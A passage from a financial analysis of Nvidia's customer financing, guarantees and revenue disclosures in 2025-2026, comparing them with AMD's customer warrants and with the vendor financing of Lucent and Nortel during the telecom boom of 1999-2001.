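Until 2025, Nvidia divided its revenue among countries by billing address. It now uses the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, and Singapore no longer appears in its table of revenue by country. *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026) dates the change to mid-2025. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the change came after the newspaper's October 2025 article on Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore suspected of evading US export controls. Both dates could be roughly right if the last table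 that included Singapore covered the quarter to July 2025 and the next report, that November, used the new method.

Dina, citing the Financial Times, says revenue booked through Singapore had risen 70% to $104 billion when Nvidia stopped disclosing it. Nvidia's entire revenue for the six months to July 2025 was $90.8 billion, so the Singapore figure must cover a longer period. It would be 70% of the company's revenue for the nine months to October 2025, which suggests that the 70% may be Singapore's share of sales rather than its growth.

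Nvidia had a reasonable case for the new method. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, it explained that customers centralized their invoices in Singapore but that it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. If an American cloud company asks for its bills in Singapore, investors learn more when Nvidia lists the sale under the United States.

But Nvidia could have published both tables. Instead, readers lost their only regular sign of how much business passed through Singapore, at a time when US officials wanted to know whether chips were reaching China through other countries. A sudden rise in bills sent to Singapore would not prove smuggling, but it would give investors and regulators a reason to ask who the buyers were.

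A customer's headquarters are also a poor guide to where its chips are. Customers based in China, including Hong Kong, bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia's worldwide sales of edge computing products were only $7.2 billion, so some of the $7.9 billion must have been data center products. The Hopper chips Nvidia shipped to China under license were worth less than $0.9 billion. The rest may include networking equipment, or parts for servers that Chinese and Hong Kong manufacturers build for buyers in other countries.

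Sales to customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion in the April quarter to $27.0 billion in the July quarter, while sales to customers based in the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. American demand probably didn't fall; a large cloud company may have begun buying its racks through a Taiwanese server maker. The Taiwan figure has since become more important because Nvidia is reviewing some of its shipments there.

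### The SEC inquiry and the late quarterly report

The Wall Street Journal reported on November 17, 2026 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating Nvidia, including whether its disclosures had misled investors. Three days later, Reuters reported that the SEC's enforcement staff were examining potential accounting issues, and Nvidia's shares fell 14%. According to Dina, a source told the New York Times that the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to civil charges.

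Neither Reuters nor the Times could identify the accounting issues, though both mentioned the change to the country table. That change moves sales between countries without changing the total. An inquiry into guarantees, fair values or payments to customers could affect reported revenue, but no public evidence shows the SEC is examining them. The SEC would not tell Estrada whether an investigation existed.

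Nvidia usually files its full quarterly report on the day it announces its results. In November it announced its results without filing the report, and it rewrote about a third of its standard warnings to investors, according to footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026). The new warnings covered government inquiries and revenue under Nvidia's agreements with neoclouds.

On December 4, the deadline for its quarterly report, Nvidia told the SEC that the report would be late because the company had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls. These are flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Nvidia blamed senior managers for failing to set the right tone and to report relationships as its code of conduct required. The board is investigating relationships including Huang's with a former Megaspeed executive and that of Ajay Puri, the former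 head of worldwide field operations, with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer. The investigation now also covers possible breaches of export controls, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026).

MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) reports that the audit committee of Nvidia's board decided investors should no longer rely on management's conclusion in the last annual report that the company's financial controls worked. The decision also covers the report on those controls by Nvidia's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. The committee did not withdraw the accounts themselves. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, took the notice to mean that the weakness in controls had not caused any misstatement, which he thought removed the bigger risk.

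That may be too early to conclude. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reported that Nvidia is still checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, and whether they affect its accounting. The finding about senior managers also matters more for figures that rely on their judgment. An auditor can check a sale of racks against delivery records and bank payments, but the value of a private lab's shares, or of a 20-year guarantee, depends much more on what managers assume and tell the auditor.

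In 2006, a review of past stock-option grants also delayed an Nvidia quarterly report by several weeks, and the company had to correct three years of accounts, according to MarketWatch. That review concerned accounting from the start, whereas the 2026 review began with executives' conduct. Nvidia intends to file the October report by December 9, the end of the five-day extension the rules allow.

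## Financing as a price cut that the margin does not show

Accounting rules determine when a loss on a customer appears and on which line, but they don't change what the customer gets. A neocloud that pays Nvidia $100 for a system and also gets something worth $8 from Nvidia has paid a net $92, whatever margin Nvidia reports.

### Effective price and effective margin

The effective price is the invoice price minus the value of anything the seller gives the buyer in return, such as cheap capital or a guarantee. The effective margin is the gross margin at that price:

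effective margin = (effective price − cost) ÷ effective price

Suppose again that a system sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25. If Nvidia takes $8 off the price, its revenue is $92, its gross profit is $67 and its gross margin is 72.8%. If it instead charges the full $100 but pays the customer $20 for shares worth $12, the customer still gains $8 and Nvidia still loses $8. But if Nvidia records the shares at $20, its revenue is $100 and its reported margin is 75%. The $8 loss appears in other income, and only when Nvidia writes the shares down.

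A guarantee can have the same effect. Suppose the customer borrows $60 of the price, and Nvidia promises to cover the lenders' losses if the customer defaults. If those losses average 7.5% of the loan, the promise costs Nvidia an expected $4.50.

| Case | Invoice | Value given to the buyer | Effective price | Reported margin | Effective margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No support | $100 | $0 | $100.00 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
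| Open discount of $8 | $92 | $0 | $92.00 | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| $20 paid for shares worth $12 | $100 | $8.00 | $92.00 | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| Guarantee on $60 of loans | $100 | $4.50 | $95.50 | 75.0% | 73.8% |

The last two rows assume that Nvidia records the shares at cost and the guarantee at almost nothing. If it deducted the $8 or the $4.50 from revenue, the two margins would match.

Nvidia's figures put some limits on the gap between its reported and effective margins. In the six months to July 26, 2026, it had revenue of $177.8 billion, a cost of revenue of about $44.6 billion and a gross margin of 74.9%. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies. If a fifth of that money had been an overpayment to customers, its effective margin would have been 73.7%. For the effective margin to fall to 71.5%, the middle of its forecast for January, the overpayment would have to have been about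 $21 billion, half of what it spent on shares. That is hard to believe, especially as some of the money went to suppliers.

Guarantees add to the gap. If the Ohio guarantee has an expected cost of $12 billion, the illustrative figure used earlier, and the first racks there sell for $170 billion, Nvidia's effective margin on those racks is about 73%. If OpenAI is twice as likely to default as that figure assumes, the margin is about 71%.

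Much larger totals have appeared in headlines. The total in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* seems to include supply commitments, which don't lower the price for any customer.

### Where support works better than a discount

A loan guarantee from Nvidia can help a buyer who is short of credit buy more systems than a discount that costs Nvidia the same. Suppose a neocloud has $120, each system costs $100, and lenders will lend $40 per system. The neocloud has to put in $60 per system, so it can buy two. If Nvidia guarantees the loans and lenders offer $60 per system, it can buy three. Without the guarantee, Nvidia would have to cut the price to $80 for the neocloud to buy three.

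| What Nvidia does | Systems sold | Effective price | Nvidia's gross profit after the cost of support | Effective margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 | $100.00 | $150.00 | 75.0% |
| Cuts the price to $80 | 3 | $80.00 | $165.00 | 68.8% |
| Guarantees $60 of loans per system | 3 | $95.50 | $211.50 | 73.8% |

Hyperscalers can already borrow cheaply, so a guarantee is worth almost nothing to them. More time to pay suits them better. Nvidia gives some of its strongest customers a full year, which lowers its effective margin on those sales to about 73.7% at an interest rate of 5%.

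Financial support also lets Nvidia charge different customers different amounts. An 8% price cut for every data center customer would have cost $8.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Giving the same benefit only to customers who account for a tenth of those sales would have cost about $0.9 billion. An open discount for those few customers would cost no more, but the others would ask for it too if they heard about it. Nvidia's purchase of shares in a customer is harder for the others to compare with their own terms.

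### AMD's warrants

AMD also gives its customers a financial incentive to buy its chips, but it does so with its own shares. On October 5, 2025, it gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the SEC, describes the warrant as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement and an incentive to buy large amounts under it.

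OpenAI earns the shares in stages. It earns the first batch after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 series accelerators, which go in its Helios racks. To earn all 160 million, OpenAI has to buy six gigawatts, directly or through other companies. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial conditions that AMD has not published. OpenAI made a binding commitment only to the first gigawatt. It loses any shares that it has not earned and become entitled to buy by October 5, 2030.

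AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) sets out almost the same terms for Meta, which received its warrant in February and has until February 2031.

International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) calculated that Meta and OpenAI would pay $3.2 million in total for shares worth about $155 billion at AMD's share price in early November. They would own about 16% of AMD. Neither had earned any shares by September 26, 2026.

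US accounting rules treat such warrants as a discount, because the customer gives nothing in return except its orders. AMD therefore has to deduct their value from revenue. It deducts part of the value with each delivery, because each purchase earns part of the warrant. The rules fix the total deduction at the warrants' estimated value on the day AMD granted them. If AMD's shares rise later, the extra cost appears elsewhere in its accounts.

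Suppose AMD sells chips for $100 that cost it $45 to make, and gives the buyer warrants worth $10 on the day of the grant. It records revenue of $90 and a margin of 50%, instead of the 55% it would record without the warrants. If the warrants are worth $30 by the time the customer can use them, AMD still records $90. But the customer has in effect paid only $70 for the chips, and AMD's effective margin is about 36%. AMD's reported margin includes the price cut it expected at the grant, but not any later increase in the warrants' value.

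AMD took a charge of $1.1 billion for the warrants in July to September 2026, when it began shipping the MI450. The charge was equal to at least a quarter of AMD's accelerator sales in those months, and it seems to come mostly from the rise in AMD's shares since the grants. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, mainly according to its share price, and that chief financial officer Jean Hu expects these revaluations to grow. AMD leaves the charge out of its adjusted earnings. Counting it as a price cut would have lowered AMD's adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 56% to about 52%.

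Meta's warrant could be worth more than Meta pays for the chips. Colliander, citing Reuters, put Meta's possible purchases at up to $60 billion over five years. At AMD's share price in early November, the warrant's 160 million shares were worth about $77 billion. But Meta can earn all of them only if AMD's share price reaches $600, and AMD's other shareholders would have gained a great deal by then. AMD's share price was much lower when it granted the warrants, so they looked far cheaper at the time.

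OpenAI and Meta gain from their warrants if AMD does well, while Nvidia gains if the customers it invests in do well. Nvidia's money can also reach customers before they buy anything, whereas AMD's customers have to pay for a gigawatt of chips before they earn any shares. So a warrant is little help to a neocloud that can't afford its first order.

Other chip companies have made similar offers. According to Colliander, Cerebras, which makes large AI chips, gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that AMD's incentives had helped some sales, but that customers' unmet need for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. If he is right, AMD could have sold many of these chips without the warrants.

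### Financing as an answer to custom chips

Some observers think Nvidia finances its weaker customers because its strongest ones are designing their own accelerators. *Why Nvidia Aids Cloud Rivals of AWS, Google and Microsoft* (Gardizy) described Nvidia's help for two smaller cloud companies as a response to the big clouds' chips. Tunguz (2026) made a similar argument in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, contrasting the hyperscalers, which are building chips to replace Nvidia's, with neoclouds and labs, which he thought needed Nvidia's financial support and built no competing chips.

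The argument starts from the premise that hyperscalers have alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon already run much of their own work on their own chips, though no hyperscaler has stopped buying from Nvidia. The premise is sound for the coming years, but these alternatives hadn't reduced Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers by October 2026.

It also assumes that Nvidia expected to lose some of their orders. The only direct evidence is Huang's reported remark to his finance staff, summarized by Dina, that the big clouds' plans had left Nvidia with surplus wafers and memory.

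A surplus like that would give Nvidia a strong reason to support other buyers. Suppose $15 of a system's $25 cost is for wafers and memory that Nvidia has to pay for anyway. If it doesn't build the system, it saves only the other $10. If it has no other use for the parts, selling the system at any effective price above $10 is better than writing them off, so Nvidia could give a buyer almost $90 of support on a $100 system.

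But memory was scarce in 2026, so Nvidia could probably have used its surplus in other products or resold it, perhaps at a profit. Also, if the surplus had been driving the support, Nvidia should have offered more support in August instead of pausing deals, and it would have had little reason to keep adding to its supply commitments.

The next premise is that neoclouds and labs can't buy enough without help. This is well supported for neoclouds, since their purchases depend on how much they can borrow. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank for buyers beyond the tech giants. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management told Fortune that Nvidia was propping up customers in order to grow, and that those it funded were getting weaker.

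If Shalett is right, each new guarantee is a bigger price cut than the last, even if its terms are the same. In the $100 example, if the lenders' average loss rises from 7.5% to 20%, the cost of the guarantee rises from $4.50 to $12 and the effective margin falls to 71.6%.

The premise is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised tens of billions of dollars from several suppliers and could each probably have replaced any one of those suppliers. OpenAI is also designing its own accelerator, so Tunguz was wrong to treat the labs as customers without competing chips.

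Finally, the support has to sustain Nvidia's sales and list prices. Tunguz noted that the share of data center sales going to buyers other than hyperscalers fell from 45.3% in the July quarter to 44.1% in the October quarter, as Nvidia tightened its financing terms. The drop is weak evidence that financing sustains sales, because Nvidia probably agreed most of the October deliveries before it tightened the terms, and sales to these buyers still grew 18%. Their share had been 41% in July 2025, so it rose only about four percentage points in a year when Nvidia's spending on shares rose 35-fold. But this split between buyers misses some of the effect, because a lab that spends Nvidia's money at Microsoft adds to hyperscaler sales.

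### Exclusivity in return for support

A seller that fears competition from custom chips would want its financing to exclude them. The Ohio guarantee does this explicitly, since the site must use almost only Nvidia's systems for at least 20 years.

Nvidia's share purchases seem to have looser terms. A Wall Street Journal report that Low (2026) reposted in March found that they don't explicitly require the money to be spent on Nvidia's technology, but that they do keep customers attached to Nvidia and steer them away from rival chips.

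Even without a contractual obligation, a neocloud that hopes for another guarantee next year, or early delivery of the newest racks, has a reason not to fill a building with AMD's chips. Gioino (2026) reported in *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was* that neoclouds had the most to lose when Huang resigned in November. Signed guarantees bind Nvidia no matter who runs it, so the neoclouds mainly stood to lose the prospect of more support. Huang's return later that month presumably restored some of that prospect.

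Exclusivity makes Nvidia's support worth less to the buyer. If the support is worth $8 but the buyer gives up $5 worth of freedom to choose cheaper chips, the buyer is only $3 better off, and the effective price is $97 instead of $92. Nvidia may get some of its money back later. In the earlier example, a customer who could switch easily forced Nvidia to cut its price from $95 to $83. If an exclusive site replaces its racks twice and Nvidia avoids that $12 discount each time, it saves $24 per system in return for support that initially cost it $4.50 or $8. The buyer could still delay replacing its racks or build elsewhere, which would limit how much Nvidia could charge.

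AMD's warrants reward customers for buying more from AMD but let them buy from other suppliers too. OpenAI and Meta both still buy from Nvidia.

### Objections to the hidden discount

Nvidia reported more demand than it could supply while it gave most of this support. A company in that position has no need to offer hidden discounts. If another customer would have paid $100 for the same system, the guarantee on $60 of loans cost Nvidia $4.50 without winning it a sale. Nvidia's reported price increases of more than 15% for early 2027 also make a large hidden discount unlikely. If the price of a $100 system rises to $115 and Nvidia gives back $8, the customer still pays 7% more than before.

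This objection is stronger against the claim that Nvidia had to cut its prices in 2026 than against the claim that it was preparing for later years. The Ohio leases, for example, start in 2028 at the earliest. Supporting neoclouds could also keep customers in business that will still need Nvidia's chips if the hyperscalers buy fewer. Nvidia would then be paying now for sales that it might otherwise have to win with discounts.

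Nvidia's stakes have also risen in value, but a later gain doesn't show that the price was fair when Nvidia bought them. If Nvidia paid $20 for shares worth $12, the extra $8 was in effect a discount for the customer, even if a boom later raised the shares to $30.

The price that other investors paid is a better test. Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, reported that Nvidia had put $3 billion into the same Meta share sale. Meta's shares trade every day, so Nvidia could hardly have hidden a large discount in that purchase. The same goes for its stake in CoreWeave. A discount is easier to hide in an investment in a private company. According to the Journal, deals that Nvidia joined made up 27% of the value of all venture deals worldwide over the past year. Outside investors in those rounds would normally pay about the same price as Nvidia, but they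 may have accepted a high price because Nvidia's presence suggested that the company would get Nvidia's chips.

The guarantees also have an innocent explanation. Neoclouds are new, and lenders have little experience of how long AI chips keep earning money, so they may charge too much. Suppose the $60 loan runs for five years, and the neocloud pays 9% interest without a guarantee and 6% with one. The guarantee saves it about $5 in today's money. If the true average loss on such loans is only 2.5%, the guarantee costs Nvidia $1.50, and Nvidia's effective margin is 74.6%. Nvidia can give the customer a $5 benefit for $1.50 because it has judged the risk better than the lenders.

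Nvidia is well placed to do this because it knows more than any bank about its chips and could use or resell the ones it recovered from a failed customer. In 2026, rents for older chips also held up better than a cautious lender would have expected. But Nvidia profits from every sale a guarantee makes possible, which gives it a reason to think lenders are too cautious. It also seems to have had no settled way of judging its smaller guarantees, so it was probably not sure the banks were wrong.

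## The telecom equipment makers of 1999 to 2001 as a comparison

Other equipment makers have backed customers that banks were wary of lending to. In the late 1990s, Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest makers of telephone and internet equipment, lent heavily to young carriers that were building networks to compete with the established phone companies. Many of those carriers went bankrupt. By September 2001, Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion to cover possible losses on the $3.0 billion that its customers had borrowed from it or with its guarantee.

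### Lending to win orders

Lucent was AT&T's equipment business until 1996. In September 2000, its financing commitments to customers came to $8.1 billion, or 28% of that year's sales, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2001). Loans made up $6.7 billion of the total and guarantees the rest. Customers had used only $2.0 billion by then.

Some customers would not let a supplier bid for their projects unless it arranged long-term financing. Nortel, a Canadian competitor, had $5.2 billion of similar commitments at the end of 2000. Nortel's *Form 10-K* for 2001 attributed them to competition during the two previous years.

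Carriers with good credit could borrow from banks, so the suppliers' financing appealed most to those that couldn't. An analyst named Surtees told IT World Canada that vendor financing tends to attract "much more risky borrowers" (*Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model*).

| Lucent, year to September | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, $ billion | 27.0 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
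| Gross margin | 48.0% | 40.5% | 9.7% |
| Cash from operations, $ billion | −1.6 | −0.7 | −3.4 |
| Provisions for bad debts and customer loans, $ billion | 0.07 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Average days that customers took to pay | 95 | 114 | 80 |

Lucent's margin fell 7.5 points in fiscal 2000, while its sales were still growing 7%. It had been late with a new optical product, and it reported more competitive pricing in other lines. Customers were also taking longer to pay. The slump appeared in margin, cash flow and receivables before it appeared in sales.

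In fiscal 2001 Lucent charged most of its losses on customer loans to operating expenses, so those losses contributed little to the collapse in its gross margin. Inventory write-downs cut the margin by about six points. Falling sales cut it by more, because Lucent had to spread its factories' fixed costs over fewer products. Nvidia owns no chip factories, but its commitments to buy wafers and memory would have a similar effect if its sales fell.

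### Winstar, from credit line to bankruptcy

Winstar offered local and long-distance phone service and was building a broadband network. In October 1998, Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line to buy equipment and services, secured by nearly all of Winstar's assets. Winstar agreed to buy from Lucent at least 65% of what it needed in the first year and 70% after that. The history below comes mainly from Sloviter's 2009 opinion for a US appeals court, *In re Winstar Communications*.

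Lucent's first loan to Winstar worked as intended. Winstar raised $1.15 billion from banks, $1.6 billion from bonds and almost $1 billion from shares, and in May 2000 it repaid the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. Lucent had sold its equipment, and outside investors had taken over the risk. Lucent immediately gave Winstar a second $2 billion credit line, with weaker security and no more than $1 billion outstanding at once.

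Lucent then used its position as lender to push sales. In the last month of each quarter, Winstar bought on average eight times as much from Lucent as in other months, and it paid for some goods that never left Lucent's warehouse.

In September 2000, Winstar agreed to pay Lucent $135 million for software that Winstar's negotiator valued at about $25 million. According to the SEC's 2004 complaint against Lucent, the company promised in return a $35 million credit on later purchases, a $45 million credit toward a laboratory, and cheaper equipment. It also gave a $10 million credit that it recorded properly. The credits reduced Winstar's effective price to at most $45 million, a third of the invoice. Lucent's sales team put October dates on the letters containing the other promises so that the accountants wouldn't deduct them from September's revenue. Lucent recorded $125 million of revenue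 from the sale, all of it profit, which made up 26% of its pre-tax income for the quarter.

That November, Siemens, a competitor of Lucent, agreed to lend Winstar $200 million. Lucent threatened to stop lending to Winstar unless Winstar gave it the money, and in December Winstar paid Lucent $188 million. Early in 2001, Lucent refused to pay a Winstar subsidiary about $62 million for building work. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on April 18, 2001, two and a half years after the first credit line.

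Lucent claimed nearly $1 billion from Winstar's bankruptcy estate. Its agreement with the trustee entitled it to about $21 million on its secured claims. The courts also ordered it to return the $188 million because the two companies had not dealt with each other at arm's length.

No evidence has emerged that Nvidia forces the neoclouds it supports to take racks they don't want. It would have had little reason to do so in 2026, when other buyers were waiting. Lucent did have a reason, because it was short of orders at the end of each quarter.

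### Lucent's restatement

On November 21, 2000, Lucent announced a problem with $125 million of revenue, the same amount it had recorded on the Winstar software. Its shares fell about 16%. A month later it raised the correction to $679 million, and the shares fell another 13%. The SEC eventually counted $1.148 billion of improperly recorded revenue, including $511 million recorded too early. Some of that revenue came from distributors to whom Lucent's salespeople had privately promised the right to return unsold goods.

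The SEC (2004) announced a $25 million penalty against Lucent and fraud charges against ten people. The $1.148 billion in false revenue was about 4% of a year's sales, so it accounts for only a small part of the boom. Most of Lucent's sales to customers it financed were real, but those customers could not pay for the equipment.

### How credit amplified the boom and the bust

Vendor credit brings sales forward. Suppose carriers need 50 switches over five years and can afford ten a year. If their supplier lends them the money to buy 20 a year, it sells 20 in each of the first two years, ten in the third and none in the last two. It sells the same 50 switches, but for the first two years its business looks twice as large.

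High sales raise the share prices of the supplier and its customers, which makes it easier for both to raise money. Winstar could sell shares and bonds, repay Lucent and borrow again. The suppliers also sold their loans to banks, which let them lend the same money repeatedly. A supplier that can hold $1 billion of loans at a time and sells them every three months can finance $4 billion of purchases a year.

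The filings provide stronger evidence for the role of credit ratings than for that of share prices. Lucent listed its own credit rating and available credit among the factors that determined how much it could lend. It also gained time by raising $1.8 billion from preferred shares in August 2001.

The process reversed when outside investors stopped supplying money. According to the SEC's complaint against Nortel, capital was scarce in 2000, and by mid-October Nortel estimated internally that its revenue for the year would be almost $2 billion below its projections. In 2001, lenders became much less willing to take over the loans Nortel had made to customers. Customers who had planned to refinance could not, and stopped ordering. In the third quarter, Nortel set aside $767 million for unpaid bills and customer loans, and $750 million for unsold inventory, Tech Monitor reported.

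The equipment was worth little as collateral. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000. The best bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

Lucent's shares fell from more than $84 in late 1999 to about $5 in the spring of 2001. Rating agencies cut its debt below investment grade, and it could no longer borrow in the short-term market it had used. Lucent became more selective about lending, which reduced its sales further.

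Vendor credit explains only part of the collapse. Lucent's sales fell by $7.6 billion in fiscal 2001, including $6.1 billion in the United States. Lucent attributed half of the American decline to its largest customers, including AT&T and Verizon, which cut their orders even though they could easily pay, and most of the rest to young carriers. The young carriers therefore account for roughly $3 billion, or 40% of the total fall, and Lucent had not financed all their purchases.

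### Nvidia's support compared with Lucent's

Nvidia could have owed up to $118 billion under its guarantees as of October 25, 2026, up from $108.5 billion in July, but it had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The table also includes the $56 billion that Nvidia had committed by July to neoclouds' unsold capacity and to leases it expects to pass on to others. Lucent's figures exclude businesses it was selling.

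| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales over the past year | $28.9 billion | $361.7 billion |
| Promises to support customers | $8.1 billion | about $174 billion |
| Promises as a share of sales | 28% | 48% |
| Cash from operations over a year | −$0.7 billion | $134.4 billion (to July) |
| Main form of promise | Loans | Guarantees and rent |

Nvidia has promised more relative to sales than Lucent did, but it can also afford far more. Its promises equal about 16 months of operating cash flow, whereas Lucent was spending more cash than it took in even before its customers failed. The cash flow figure combines Nvidia's results for the half-year to July with the two earlier quarters in its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*.

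A Motley Fool article republished by Webull estimates that equipment makers lost between a third and 80% of the money they lent to carriers. At those rates, Nvidia would lose between $58 billion and $139 billion of the $174 billion, or five to twelve months of cash flow, though its cash flow would shrink in the same slump. Nvidia has also promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, more than its sales over the past year, and those contracts could cost it more than its customers' defaults. Lucent spent only $508 million settling purchase commitments with its suppliers in 2001.

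According to the same article, Nvidia is helping to arrange more than $500 billion of lending, roughly 20 times what the nine biggest lenders of the telecom era had extended, by the consulting firm McKinsey's count. The comparison exaggerates Nvidia's own risk, because other investors are supposed to supply this money. It better measures how much Nvidia's customers will depend on outside lenders, whose withdrawal ruined the telecom carriers.

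### Loans, shares and guarantees

Lucent's loans should have been safer than Nvidia's shares because lenders rank ahead of shareholders. Winstar's bankruptcy suggests that this advantage is small when the equipment is worth little. Nvidia also can't lose more on its shares than it has already paid for them, whereas a guarantee could require further payments.

A supplier can often withdraw a promise to lend when its customer gets into trouble. Nortel's unused commitments fell from $4.1 billion to $1.6 billion in 2001 as customers missed the conditions for borrowing or cut their purchases. Nvidia has some of the same protection at the Ohio campus before building starts. Kress said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).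 But after a lease begins, a default by OpenAI would trigger Nvidia's obligation rather than end it.

### The largest buyers

Nvidia's largest customers are richer than Lucent's borrowers were. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) puts the combined 2024 operating cash flow of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at $451 billion. But Lucent also had financially strong customers, and one of them, AT&T, cut its purchases by $1.7 billion in fiscal 2001. A buyer's wealth reduces the seller's risk of unpaid bills much more than its risk of canceled projects.

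The hyperscalers also depend more on outside money than they did in 2024. Oracle, then Meta, and now Google have turned to debt to build data centers, according to *how to price a gpu loan* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026).

Young companies may matter more to Nvidia than they did to Lucent. Lucent lost roughly $3 billion of sales, about a tenth of its 2000 total, mainly because struggling American carriers bought less. Sridharan and Raghavendra write in *The Guarantor of Last Resort* that AI labs will provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year.

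If Nvidia gave its customers less financial support, other buyers could take some of the chips. Nandlall (2026), in *Nvidia, post-Huang*, expected that a slowdown in financing could shift computing capacity toward hyperscalers and customers with longer contracts. Lucent had no replacement buyers in 2001 because its large customers were cutting back too.

### Idle fiber and busy chips

Carriers laid far more fiber than they needed. Tunguz wrote that networks used less than 0.002% of available capacity, and that speeds could rise 60,000-fold. One divided by 60,000 is about 0.0017%, so the first figure probably restates the second. It would then reflect how much traffic the cables could carry with better equipment, not how many were unused. The goods that Winstar left in Lucent's warehouse are firmer evidence of idle equipment, though only for one customer.

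In Nvidia's November 2025 results, Huang described cloud GPUs as "sold out". The rise in rents during 2026 is better evidence of demand because it doesn't depend on the seller's word. On this point Nvidia looks much safer than Lucent did, at least for now. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) warned that financing more capacity than the market can absorb could lead to weaker prices, slower orders and losses on guarantees or investments.

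Accelerators lose their value faster than fiber, which can stay useful for decades. Amazon shortened the accounting life of its servers from six years to five in 2025, and Tunguz cited an unnamed Google chip specialist who said a busy data center GPU lasts one to three years. But lenders to a failed neocloud could rent its GPUs to many other companies. Lucent's switches and optical equipment were harder to resell because Lucent often built them for one customer and would have had to modify them for another, according to the SEC's complaint.

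The fast aging of accelerators is bad for lenders but could shorten a slump for Nvidia. Unused fiber from 2000 could still meet demand ten years later, whereas surplus accelerators from 2028 would be largely obsolete by the mid-2030s, and customers would need new ones.

### What the 2026 guarantees changed

In October 2025, Tunguz calculated that Nvidia's investments and planned investments of $110 billion equaled 67% of its revenue, compared with 24% for Lucent's commitments. Tunguz still thought Nvidia was in a much stronger position because of its cash flow, credit rating, profitable customers and fully used chips.

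Most of that $110 billion was Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which shrank to $30 billion, but other support has replaced it. Nvidia's $174 billion of promises and the $98.9 billion of shares it held in July together equal about 75% of its sales over the past year, even though its sales have more than doubled since Tunguz wrote. This total overstates Nvidia's support for customers because some of the shares are in suppliers.

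The reasons for thinking Nvidia could survive a few failures still hold. The Financial Times' *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t* (2026) put Nvidia's liquid assets at $80 billion and its operating cash at around $200 billion a year, and called insolvency a distant worry. Tunguz also found no sign of accounting manipulation at Nvidia. None has come to light since, but his finding is less reassuring now that Nvidia has admitted material weaknesses in its controls and the SEC is investigating.

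The guarantees mainly changed how long Nvidia stays exposed. Under the 2025 plan, it could have lost no more than it had already invested in OpenAI. The Ohio leases run for 20 years, from 2028 at the earliest. In the earlier illustration, Nvidia's exposure under the leases peaks at about $94 billion around 2032. That is less than nine months of its current cash flow, but it would be nearly three years' worth if competition and a slump had cut that cash flow by three-quarters.

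## How much of Nvidia's sales reflects end demand

End demand is spending on computing that users of AI pay for in the end, and not investors or suppliers. Skeptics think that much of Nvidia's revenue fails this test because the money came from Nvidia. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nvidia funds its customers.
2. The customers spend the money on Nvidia's products.
3. Without the money, they would buy less.
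4. Nvidia's sales therefore overstate demand.

Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that Nvidia's support makes it harder to know how much customers would buy without it.

"Demand" here can mean either what customers would buy without Nvidia's help or what users will eventually pay for. A lab that buys computing with a pension fund's money doesn't need Nvidia's help, but its users haven't paid for that computing.

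### Nvidia funds its customers

Nvidia doesn't dispute this, only the amount. In its November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia called its investments a small fraction of its revenue and mentioned a single guarantee for a partner. Both statements were accurate then but are now out of date.

| | In the November 2025 memo | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investments in private companies | $4.7 billion in nine months, 3% of revenue | $31.0 billion in the six months to July 2026, 17% of revenue |
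| Guarantees for partners | One, for up to $860 million | Up to $118 billion in October 2026 |
| Average time customers take to pay | 53 days | 60 days in July 2026 |

The memo's figures covered only what Nvidia had already spent or signed. Two months earlier, Nvidia had announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

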